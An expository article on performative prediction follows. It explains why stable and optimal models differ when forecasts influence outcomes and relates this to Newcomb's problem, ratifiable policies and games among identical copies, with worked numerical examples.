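The first row shows the model that would be right if the coin didn't react. The stable model's forecast exactly matches the probability that results from it. The optimal model overstates the probability by ten percentage points but still has a lower loss, because a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that does so 76.7% of the time. Compared with the stable model, its squared bias adds 0.01 to the loss, while the lower variance subtracts 0.0189. Refitting the optimal model to its own data would change its forecast from 90% to 80%. Later sections discuss what happens after that refit and whether such a biased forecast is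 acceptable.

To see why some bias always pays here, start at the stable model, θₛ, and raise θ by a small amount h. The true probability rises by only εh, so the prediction overshoots by (1 − ε)h and the squared bias is (1 − ε)²h². The variance falls by 2εθₛh + ε²h². For a small enough h, the fall in variance, which is proportional to h, exceeds the rise in squared bias, which is proportional to h². In total, the loss changes by

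−2εθₛh + (1 − 2ε)h².

The best step is h = εθₛ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.133 in this example and leads from 0.267 to 0.4. Substituting it back, with θₛ = μ/(1 − ε), gives the gap in loss between the stable and the optimal model:

L(θₛ, θₛ) − L(θₒ, θₒ) = μ²ε² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²),

where θₒ is the optimal model. With these numbers the gap is 0.0089, or about 5% of the stable model's loss.

The formula for the gap in loss contains ε squared, so the gap shrinks quickly as the reaction weakens. If ε is 0.025 instead of 0.25, the stable prediction is 70.5% and the optimal one 71.1%. The distance between the models is about 25 times smaller, and the gap in loss about 320 times smaller. The gap can grow large as ε approaches ½, because 1 − 2ε approaches zero and the loss curve becomes so flat that a small steering slope can put the optimal model very far from the stable one.

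If ε is negative, the outcome moves away from the prediction, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. With ε = −0.25, the stable model predicts 66%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 63.3%, and the true probability is then 66.7%. The lower prediction makes the likelier outcome still more likely, so the coin is easier to predict. When ε is positive, the optimal model achieves the same effect by overstating the probability.

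### A strong reaction with no gap

It would be natural to conclude that the two solutions differ whenever people react, and that a stronger reaction drives them further apart. A museum that publishes a forecast of tomorrow's visitors is a simple counterexample. Suppose that a forecast of θ visitors leads to an average attendance of 300 − 0.5θ, because some people stay away when they expect a crowd. Actual attendance varies around that average with a standard deviation of 20, whatever the forecast. Then

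L(θ, φ) = 400 + (300 − 0.5θ − φ)².

The stable forecast, which equals the average attendance it causes, is 200. Its loss is 400. No other forecast can have a lower loss, since the squared term is never negative, so 200 is also optimal. The two solutions coincide even though the reaction is twice as strong as in the coin example: publishing 200 instead of 0 keeps 100 people away.

The same holds for any outcome equal to a + εθ plus noise of fixed variance σ², provided ε is not 1. Both solutions are a/(1 − ε), because the lowest attainable loss is σ² wherever the forecast moves the data. Pushing attendance up or down, for example, makes it no easier to predict. A coin is different because its variance depends on its mean, so pushing the probability towards 0 or 1 makes the outcome more certain.

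When ε is 1, the outcome moves one for one with the forecast and differs from it by a on average. Every forecast therefore has the same loss, σ² + a², so all of them are optimal. If a is not zero, none is stable, because an analyst could always correct the error on the existing data.

Miller and colleagues give an example of the reverse situation, in which the forecast changes only the variance. The outcome has a fixed mean m and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast. With m = 10 and ε = 0.5, the stable forecast is 10, because the mean is the best forecast for any fixed variance. Its expected squared error is 5² = 25. A forecast of 8 misses the mean by 2 but reduces the standard deviation to 4, so its expected squared error is 2² + 4² = 20, the lowest possible. In general, the optimum is m/(1 + ε²), while the stable forecast is m for every ε.

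With squared error, a forecast that matches the mean is also optimal as long as the choice of forecast doesn't affect the variance.

### A limit on the distance

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a part of the literature that looks for stable models as a stand-in for optimal ones, since stable models are easier to find. The main justification is a bound proved by Perdomo and colleagues. Under their assumptions, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

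distance between θₛ and θₒ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Each constant measures a different part of the problem:

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they induce are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance. That is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- **L_z** limits how much the loss of a fixed model can change when a data point moves by one unit.
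- **γ** measures how sharply the loss curves upward in the model's parameters, a property called strong convexity. On any fixed data, a model at a distance d from the best fit has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.

The proof compares the two models on the same data. Let d be the distance between them.

1. On the data that the stable model induces, the stable model is the best fit. Strong convexity therefore gives L(θₛ, θₒ) − L(θₛ, θₛ) ≥ γd²/2.
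2. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, so L(θₒ, θₒ) ≤ L(θₛ, θₛ). Replacing the second term in step 1 gives L(θₛ, θₒ) − L(θₒ, θₒ) ≥ γd²/2.
3. This last difference scores the same model, θₒ, on two sets of data. The sets are at most εd apart, so it is at most L_zεd.
4. Hence γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

For the coin, we restrict θ to between 0 and ½ so that every prediction is a probability. Then L_z = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is ε. With ε = 0.25, the two models can be at most 0.25 apart, and the true distance is 0.133.

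Perdomo and colleagues bound the gap in loss by multiplying the distance by L_θ + L_zε. L_θ limits the learning slope, which is how quickly the loss changes with the scored model, and L_zε limits the steering slope. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the same sum to limit the steepness of L(θ, θ). For the coin, the bound is 0.56, more than sixty times the true gap of 0.0089, because it assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from one model to the other.

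The inequalities in the proof yield a much tighter limit. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one saves at most L_zεd by moving the data and costs at least γd²/2 in fit. The net saving is largest when d = L_zε/γ, so the gap in loss is at most

(L_zε)²/(2γ).

For the coin, this bound is 0.0156, less than twice the true gap. Because the bound contains ε squared, the gap shrinks quickly as people's reactions weaken in any problem that meets these assumptions.

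*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) proves a similar bound for policies that change the environment in which they operate. The bound grows as the environment reacts more strongly and shrinks as the weight of the regularization penalty increases. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) bounds the distance between the stable and optimal models when models are designed to withstand errors in the estimated data distribution, and calls it an irreducible gap. Using a faster algorithm to find the stable model doesn't reduce this distance.

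A modeller can reduce the distance between the two solutions by adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from some reference model. The penalty makes the loss curve more sharply, which increases γ, and γ is in the denominator of the bound on the distance. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues show that a suitable penalty leads to a stable model whose performative risk, measured without the penalty, exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε), for ε below 1. Oesterheld and colleagues object to using such a penalty for probability forecasts, because a forecaster scored with it no longer does best by reporting her true belief, even when her forecast influences nothing.

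The distance bound rules out little when the reaction is strong. Suppose a forecast p of up to 80% is almost self-fulfilling, so that the true probability is 0.008 + 0.99p, and that for higher forecasts the true probability stays at 80%. The only stable forecast is 80%, with a loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0% leads to a true probability of 0.8% and a loss of 0.008, the lowest possible. The bound permits a distance of 0.99 between these two forecasts, and the actual distance is 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with reactions of this kind, the distance can be almost 1 under any strictly proper scoring rule.

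### When the stable model is the worst one

The slope can be zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Miller and colleagues use this fact to build a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In one dimension, the model θ induces a single data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2.

One example is an investor who holds a position θ between −10 and 10, where a negative θ is a bet that the price will fall. She earns θz if the price changes by z, and the position costs her θ²/2, so β = γ = 1. Her trades move the price by 0.8θ.

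If she holds nothing, the price doesn't change, and given that price, holding nothing is her best choice. So θ = 0 is stable. No other position is, because at any other θ, taking the price change of 0.8θ as given, she would prefer a position of 0.8θ. But if she buys 10 units, the price rises by 8. She then earns 80, pays 50 and is left with 30. In general her performative risk is

L(θ, θ) = −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ²,

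which is highest at zero. With a larger limit on her position, the gap can be as large as one likes. The distance bound is no help, because it permits a distance of 16 and no allowed position is more than 10 away from zero.

Both slopes are zero at θ = 0, so the investor's position meets the condition for an interior stable model even though it is the worst possible position. The investor could never learn this from data collected at the stable point, because those data contain no price movements. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber for this reason.

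The test becomes sufficient if L(θ, θ) is convex, since a convex curve is lowest wherever its slope is zero. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the model, with constant γ.
- The sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), where β limits how much the learning slope changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- L(θ, φ) is convex in θ for every fixed φ, a condition they call mixture dominance.

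For the investor, the threshold is ½. If her trades moved the price by only 0.4θ, her performative risk would be 0.1θ², and holding nothing would be both stable and optimal. When they move it by 0.8θ, holding nothing is the worst choice. The threshold for the coin is also ½, where the factor 1 − 2ε in its loss reaches zero.

When L(θ, θ) is convex, a zero slope at the stable point is enough to make that point optimal, but convexity doesn't guarantee a zero slope there. In the example where the forecast changes the variance, L(θ, θ) is convex for every ε, yet the stable and optimal forecasts differ.

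### Problems with no stable model, or with too many

Some problems have an optimal model but no stable one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also uses, the model is a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. This could happen with a traffic app that publishes the probability of a jam on a bridge. If the app publishes 50% or more, all the drivers avoid the bridge and there is no jam, but if it publishes anything less, they all use the bridge and there is a jam.

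The best forecast for the resulting data is 0% after any forecast of 50% or more, and 100% after any lower forecast. No forecast is the best one for the data it produces, so none is stable. The optimal forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, because every other forecast differs from the outcome by more than 0.5.

The example depends on the sudden jump in drivers' behaviour at 50%. A distribution map that is ε-sensitive for some finite ε cannot have such jumps. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the map is ε-sensitive in this way, the loss is jointly continuous in the data and the model and convex in the model, and the allowed models form a closed and bounded set.

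The app could also randomise. Suppose it publishes 50% on half of all days and 49% on the others. Half the days have a jam, so the single forecast that would have done best on the pooled data is 50%, with a loss of 0.25. The app's own average loss is 0.2551. Replacing 49% with a number closer to 50% narrows the gap but never closes it, because the lower forecast is always off by more than 0.5.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) constructs another problem in which mixtures of models come arbitrarily close to stability but never reach it. It also shows that even approximate stability can be impossible when the loss is not convex. In its example, every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼.

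At the other extreme, every model can be stable. Miller and colleagues consider an outcome that is random with mean θx and standard deviation θx, where x is a positive feature and θ can be any number from zero upwards. The model predicts θx, so each prediction is right on average, and more data would never give an analyst a reason to change the model. But the expected squared error is θ² times the average of x², so only θ = 0 is optimal, and a model's stability is no guide to how good it is. They suggest a real example of a self-fulfilling prediction, in which a student stops studying because a model predicts a poor exam result.

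### How common is a difference?

The examples so far could be special cases. For probability forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a difference is the normal case. With two outcomes and squared error, let f(p) be the probability that results from publishing p, and f′(p) its slope. Then

slope of L(p, p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the learning slope, which is zero when the forecast is accurate. The second is the steering slope, which must also be zero for an accurate forecast between 0% and 100% to be optimal. This happens only if the forecast is exactly 50% or if f′(p) is zero, meaning that a slightly different forecast would leave the probability almost unchanged. None of the three accurate forecasts in the bank-run example meets either condition. Their steering slopes are 0.32 at 10%, −0.245 at 60% and −0.512 at 90%.

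The theorem covers any number of outcomes and any twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule. It assumes that the reaction f is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions. The main condition is that the values of f and its rates of change at each point have a joint probability density with a fixed upper limit, so no exact combination of them has positive probability. Then, with probability one, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both accurate and optimal.

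With two outcomes, the idea of the proof can be seen on the graph of f. An accurate forecast is a point where the graph crosses the diagonal. For that forecast to be optimal, the graph must be flat at the crossing, or the crossing must be at the probability where an accurate forecast gets its lowest expected score (50% for squared error). A curve drawn at random from a suitable family of smooth curves meets either condition with probability zero. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process, a standard way to draw smooth random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

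The theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. If a forecast has no influence, f is constant and its slope is zero everywhere, so the accurate forecast is optimal. A family of reactions that gave this case a positive probability would violate the density condition. The theorem therefore applies only to forecasts that people respond to, and it doesn't establish that most forecasts get a response. It also excludes forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both accurate and optimal. Finally, it covers only forecasts of probabilities, whose variance depends on their mean. The museum forecasts visitor numbers instead, and its forecast is both accurate and optimal for a whole family of reactions.

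"Almost surely different" can also mean different by a negligible amount. Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error in an optimal forecast that lies strictly between 0% and 100%:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error equals the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin, this is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, the ten percentage points in the table. An influential forecast can therefore be almost accurate near 50% but far off near 90%, even with the same influence.

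Oesterheld and colleagues also measured typical errors in simulations with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, and 948 produced a result within the time limit. The optimal forecast was on average 0.100 away from the distribution it led to and 0.152 away from the accurate forecast. These are straight-line distances between lists of probabilities, which can be at most about 1.41. The strength of the reaction had a weaker, though more reliable, effect on these errors than how far the accurate forecast was from giving all outcomes equal probability. The averages depend on how the simulation generated its reactions, so they are a rough guide to the size of the errors and don't measure how often real forecasts go wrong.

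A different scoring rule can bring the two solutions closer together. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any limit on the slope of f, there is a strictly proper rule that keeps the error of the optimal forecast below any chosen tolerance. But any such rule must make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. They compare this imbalance to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions with a given limit on their slope. When the reaction is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the reaction's strength.

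## Is choosing a model as a commitment the same as judging a policy rather than an act?

Philosophers have argued over a very similar choice since 1969, when Robert Nozick wrote about Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would one-box.

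*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) compares what the two theories recommend when the predictor is right nine times out of ten. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the payoff the agent should expect, given that she performs them. If she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.9, so she expects $900,000. If she two-boxes, it is there with probability 0.1, so she expects $101,000, and the theory recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, and the theory recommends two-boxing.

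### A predictor that responds to probabilities

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) have the predictor forecast the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each act. They think this suits AI systems, which can choose at random with probabilities that can be read from their source code.

Let p be the predicted probability of one-boxing and p′ the probability that the agent acts on. In their version, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always holds 5, and the agent gets it only if she two-boxes. Her expected payoff is therefore

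V(p, p′) = 10p + 5(1 − p′).

| | She one-boxes (p′ = 1) | She two-boxes (p′ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor expects one-boxing (p = 1)** | 10 | 15 |
| **Predictor expects two-boxing (p = 0)** | 0 | 5 |

Policy-level evaluation ranks each policy by the outcome after the world responds to it. The predictor foresees whichever policy the agent has, so p = p′ and her payoff is V(p, p) = 5 + 5p. This is highest at p = 1, where she always one-boxes and gets 10.

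Act-level evaluation holds the prediction p fixed and varies only p′. One-boxing lowers her payoff by 5 whatever p is, so the best p′ is always 0. But the predictor foresees this, so p is also 0 and she gets V(0, 0) = 5.

If the predictor expects one-boxing, an adviser could truthfully tell the agent that taking both boxes would raise her payoff from 10 to 15. The consultant in the duopoly gave the same kind of advice. An agent whose policy is to follow such advice never gets the 15, because the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty.

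V has the same structure as the loss L(θ, φ). In both, the first argument determines how the world responds, and the second is evaluated in the resulting world.

| Models that affect their data | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| Deployed model θ | Predicted policy p |
| Scored model φ | Policy acted on, p′ |
| Distribution map D(θ) | The predictor's rule: fill the box with probability p |
| Loss L(θ, φ), where lower is better | Payoff V(p, p′), where higher is better |
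| Performative risk L(θ, θ) | Payoff V(p, p) of a correctly predicted policy |
| Optimal model: minimises L(θ, θ) | Best policy: maximises V(p, p) (one-boxing) |
| Stable model: θ minimises L(θ, φ) over φ | Ratifiable policy: p maximises V(p, p′) over p′ (two-boxing) |
| Learning slope, ∂L/∂φ | ∂V/∂p′ = −5 |
| Steering slope, ∂L/∂θ | ∂V/∂p = 10 |

Setting L = −V turns Newcomb's problem into a problem about models. In this formal sense, the answer to the question in the heading is yes: both the modeller who commits and the agent who evaluates policies choose the best entry on the diagonal, where the two arguments are equal. The modeller who best-responds and the agent who evaluates acts both look for the best entry in a single row. (Whether the parallel survives the differences between a predictor who has already acted and data that arrive later is a matter for the next section.)

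The two answers are so far apart in Newcomb's problem because the direct and indirect effects never cancel, whereas in the duopoly they cancelled at an output of 6. Each small increase in the probability of one-boxing gains twice as much through the prediction as it loses through the act. Policy-level evaluation counts both effects and therefore favors always one-boxing, while act-level evaluation favors always two-boxing because it counts only the loss.

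Bell and colleagues describe a case that lies between the puzzle and a deployed model. A company tests a self-driving car by having it choose each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and the test may well favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test compared acts while holding the other drivers' expectations fixed, but the company needed to compare policies.

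They point out that this could also be modeled as a Stackelberg game, with the company as leader and the other drivers as followers. Their framework and a distribution map are both more general, because they let the environment respond to a policy or model in any way, whereas followers in a Stackelberg game must choose a best response.

### Ratifiable policies

In the pairing table, a stable model corresponds to a ratifiable policy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the idea of ratifiability to deal with Newcomb's problem. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), such cases convinced Jeffrey that the best choice does not always have the highest evidential expected utility, the standard his own theory used. He added the requirement that an act must still be the best one if the agent chooses it.

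Philosophers also applied the test to causal decision theory. *Back to ratificationism?* describes an agent choosing between a white box and a black one, both filled by a predictor. She thinks the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar, so its expected value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if she settles on the white box, she should conclude that the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put one dollar in the white box and a thousand in the black one. Choosing the white box is not ratifiable, because deciding on it gives her a reason to switch. In the early 1980s, a popular response to such cases was to require that a choice be ratifiable.

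Bell and colleagues apply the test to policies. A policy is ratifiable if it uses only acts that are best given that the policy is the one being followed. If the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p, the values of the two acts are

- 10p for one-boxing
- 10p + 5 for two-boxing.

Two-boxing is worth more at every p, so a ratifiable policy can't put any probability on one-boxing. Only p = 0 passes.

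This test is the stability condition in different words. With the prediction fixed at p, the payoff V(p, p′) is an average of the values of the acts, weighted by the probabilities in p′. A weighted average is as high as possible exactly when all the weight is on acts with the highest value. A policy p therefore uses only the best acts exactly when

V(p, p) ≥ V(p, p′) for every p′.

This is the inequality that defines a stable model, reversed only because V measures payoffs and L measures losses.

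Bell and colleagues also prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, a counterpart to the existence theorem for stable models. If the response can jump, there may be no ratifiable policy, just as the traffic app had no stable forecast.

### Forecasts that influence nothing

Oesterheld and colleagues use ratifiability to link decision theory to their oracle game, in which a predictor chooses a forecast and a second player chooses how the world turns out. To illustrate, suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example seals its forecast in an envelope until after the event. Depositors know the forecaster's methods well enough to work out the forecast, so the probability of a run still follows the curve f(p). The forecast is now evidence of what depositors will do, but no longer a cause of it.

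A forecaster who reasons causally treats the probability of a run as fixed and does best by reporting it accurately. Her forecast is ratifiable only if it is still accurate once she accounts for depositors having anticipated it. The ratifiable forecasts are therefore the three stable ones, the Nash solutions. A forecaster who reasons evidentially compares what she should expect given each possible forecast and reports the optimal one, 100%.

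This result depends on the forecast staying in the envelope. Oesterheld and colleagues assume the forecaster believes her report affects the outcome only "acausally". If she published the forecast, it would change what depositors did, and a causal reasoner would count that effect as well.

Oesterheld and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2013 work on epistemic decision theory, which evaluates beliefs by their expected accuracy, as ordinary decision theory evaluates acts by their expected payoff. Greaves considers cases where the truth of a proposition depends on what someone believes about it. Of the theories she compares, one that combines causal reasoning with deliberation leads to Nash solutions in the oracle game, and an evidential theory leads to the optimal solution. Under the evidential theory, the forecaster in the bank run would be certain of a run while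 recognising that its probability is 94.6%. Some of Greaves's own examples also involve people who knowingly adopt inaccurate beliefs, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that those examples require beliefs about several propositions at once, while the bank run requires only one.

### Two cases in which the best policy is ratifiable

The best policy fails the test in Newcomb's problem, but it can pass in other problems, such as Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in the 1970s. Death will come for the agent tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and she survives only if she is in the other city. He has already chosen the city based on a prediction of her policy.

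In the version that Bell and colleagues use, survival is worth 10. If p is the predicted probability that she stays in Damascus, Death goes there with probability p, and

V(p, p′) = 10[p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)].

When the prediction is correct, her payoff is 20p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where she survives half the time and gets 5. The even mixture is also the only ratifiable policy, because the two cities are equally dangerous only at p = ½. If she stayed in Damascus with probability 0.6, for example, Damascus would be worth 4 to her and Aleppo 6, so she would want to leave for certain, but then Death would be waiting in Aleppo.

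Bell and colleagues also study a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which gives her about 6.67 on average. This is again the only ratifiable policy.

Without the continuity condition, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death goes to Damascus whenever she is at least 50% likely to stay there, and otherwise goes to Aleppo. Under any policy, one city is then certainly safe and the other certainly fatal. A ratifiable policy would have to send her to the safe city every time, but then Death would go there too.

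A coordination game has the opposite problem of too many ratifiable policies. An agent and her copy each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. The copy chooses independently but with the same probabilities. If the copy chooses A with probability p and the agent with probability p′, then

V(p, p′) = 2pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′).

| Probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Payoff V(p, p) | Ratifiable? |
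|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

Bell and colleagues list the three ratifiable policies. Always choosing A is the best policy. Always choosing B is worth half as much, but it is ratifiable because an agent who chose A while her copy chose B would get nothing. Choosing A a third of the time is ratifiable because it makes both acts equally valuable, but it is the worst policy of all, since V(p, p) = 2p² + (1 − p)² has its minimum at 1/3. The investor's stable position was likewise the one with the highest risk, but she had no other stable position to move to.

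### A derivation for symmetric payoffs

The best policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, but not in Newcomb's problem. This is because exchanging p and p′ leaves V unchanged in the first two problems. A short derivation shows that this symmetry is enough to make the best policy ratifiable.

Suppose that V is linear in each argument and that V(p, p′) = V(p′, p). Linearity means that a policy that follows r with probability t and p otherwise earns the average of their payoffs, weighted by t and 1 − t. Let p be the best policy, and suppose it is not ratifiable. Then some policy r earns more than p against the prediction p, so V(p, r) = V(p, p) + g, with g > 0.

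1. Let the agent follow r with a small probability t and p otherwise, and let the predictor foresee this mixture. By linearity, her payoff is (1 − t)²V(p, p) + t(1 − t)[V(p, r) + V(r, p)] + t²V(r, r).
2. By symmetry, V(r, p) is also V(p, p) + g. Substituting this and subtracting V(p, p) gives the change in her payoff, 2t(1 − t)g + t²[V(r, r) − V(p, p)].
3. The first term is roughly proportional to t and the second to t². For a small enough t, the gain in the first term is larger than any loss in the second.
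4. The mixture would then be better than p, which contradicts the assumption that p is the best policy. So p must be ratifiable.

Linearity is a weak assumption. A policy's payoff is an average over acts, so V is always linear in p′. If V is also symmetric, it must be linear in p too.

In Newcomb's problem, V is linear in both arguments but not symmetric, and the proof fails at step 2. Let p be one-boxing and r two-boxing. Two-boxing when the predictor expects one-boxing earns 15, but one-boxing when he expects two-boxing earns 0. If the agent two-boxes a tenth of the time, she gains 0.5 from the transparent box but loses 1 because the opaque box is empty more often, so her payoff falls from 10 to 9.5.

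"Symmetric" has a different meaning in game theory. Newcomb's payoffs of 10, 15, 0 and 5 also describe a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy, where one-boxing corresponds to cooperating and two-boxing to defecting. That game is symmetric in the game-theoretic sense because the players would face the same situation if they swapped places. Bell and colleagues note that in any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. But V is symmetric only if the two players also get the same payoff as each other in every outcome. They do in the coordination game, but in the prisoner's dilemma one gets 15 when the other gets 0.

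V is symmetric in Death in Damascus even though Death does not share the agent's interests, because the calculation uses only his response to her policy, not his payoffs. He responds just as a copy of her would if both were rewarded for being in different cities.

The same reasoning applies to models with one parameter. Suppose the steering slope is always k times the learning slope when the deployed and scored models are the same. The slope of L(θ, θ) is then (1 + k) times the learning slope. If k is greater than −1, these two slopes have the same sign. So whenever refitting would move the model in some direction, a small step in that direction also lowers the performative risk. No small step lowers the performative risk of an optimal model, so an optimal model is stable as long as the loss is convex in the scored model.

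A symmetric loss has k = 1. The museum forecast, with L(θ, φ) = 400 + (300 − 0.5θ − φ)², has k = ½, which is why its stable and optimal forecasts coincided even though its loss is not symmetric. In Newcomb's problem k is −2, so policy-level and act-level evaluation always favor changes in opposite directions.

Without symmetry, the loss from following a ratifiable policy can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another example from Bell and colleagues, an agent chooses between two acts, and

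V(p, p′) = p′ − 100(p − ½)²,

where p and p′ are probabilities of the first act. That act is always worth 1 more than the other, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time. But the environment punishes any policy that departs from an even mixture. The best policy takes the first act 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5, while the ratifiable policy earns −24.

### Published results on games among copies

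In a closely related argument about teams, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner pointed out in 1972 that if all members have the same payoff, the best combination of strategies must be a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who could gain by deviating would raise the payoff for the whole team. This does not settle the case of copies, which must all use the same policy.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) fill this gap in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They prove that if interchangeable team members use the same policy and no small change to that policy would raise the team's payoff, the policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single member can gain by deviating, however large the deviation. The proof generalises the one above to any number of players. If one member could gain by switching to some act, all of them could shift a little probability to that act.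 Exactly one member switching would be much more likely than several switching, so this small change would raise the team's payoff.

They illustrate this with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis go to different places and 1 if they go to the same place. Under a shared policy, the best option is for each taxi to toss a coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because if one tosses a coin, the team averages 1.5 wherever the other goes. The team could earn 2 if the taxis coordinated to go to different places, but a policy that both follow can't assign one to home and the other to work.

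In another version, each group needs both taxis, and the team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and nothing otherwise. Tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium but is now the worst shared policy. Bad ratifiable policies therefore also arise outside the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1.

Emmons and colleagues also show that if the members' payoffs differ by at most a small amount, no member can gain more than a fixed multiple of that amount by deviating. By the same reasoning, the best policy is close to ratifiable when V is only slightly asymmetric.

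Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, explain where the bad policies come from. They consider two interchangeable players with the same payoffs, so V is symmetric. A policy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself exactly when no small change would improve V(p, p) at a rate proportional to the size of the change. They credit this result to Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky and extend it to approximate equilibria. The condition holds at the best policy, but also at lower peaks and at the bottoms of valleys, where the slope is zero. In the coordination game, these are p = 1, p = 0 and p = 1/3 respectively.

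The paper's main theorem concerns how hard it is to find such a policy when there are many acts. Finding any such policy to high precision, even a bad one, belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists do not expect a fast general method. At moderate precision, repeated small improvements can find one efficiently.

### Making Newcomb's payoff symmetric

These results apply to copies with a common payoff, which Newcomb's agent and the predictor's forecast do not seem to have. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study a way to give them one. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Either way, she cares about how much money the real agent gets.

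If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, one-boxing becomes the better act even by causal standards. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. In reality, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain is ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

In the notation used here, her uncertainty replaces V(p, p′) with the average of V(p, p′) and V(p′, p), because her act might determine either the prediction or the real choice. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the average is

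5 + 2.5p + 2.5p′.

This is symmetric, and it equals the original V whenever p = p′. One-boxing is therefore still the best policy, and it is now ratifiable. Averaging makes any payoff function of this kind symmetric without changing how it ranks correctly predicted policies.

Cooper and colleagues restate a more general theorem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. If the environment depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of her, every policy that is best in advance is also ratifiable for her if she reasons causally and assigns probabilities by generalised thirding. Under generalised thirding, the probability of being in a given situation is proportional to the expected number of times that she or a copy will be in it.

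The choice of rule matters when the number of copies is uncertain. In one example, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The box is then full 75% of the time if the agent one-boxes and 25% of the time if the agent two-boxes. The agent could be in any of three equally common situations: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Generalised thirding therefore gives the agent a 1/3 probability of being the simulation. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it between the two copies, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/4.

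With $1,000 in the transparent box, both rules lead to one-boxing. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is still the better policy in advance, worth $750,000 compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. A causal reasoner who uses thirding would also one-box, because a one-third chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing $400,000. Under halfing, the expected gain from one-boxing is $250,000 and the expected loss is $300,000, so a causal reasoner would take both boxes.

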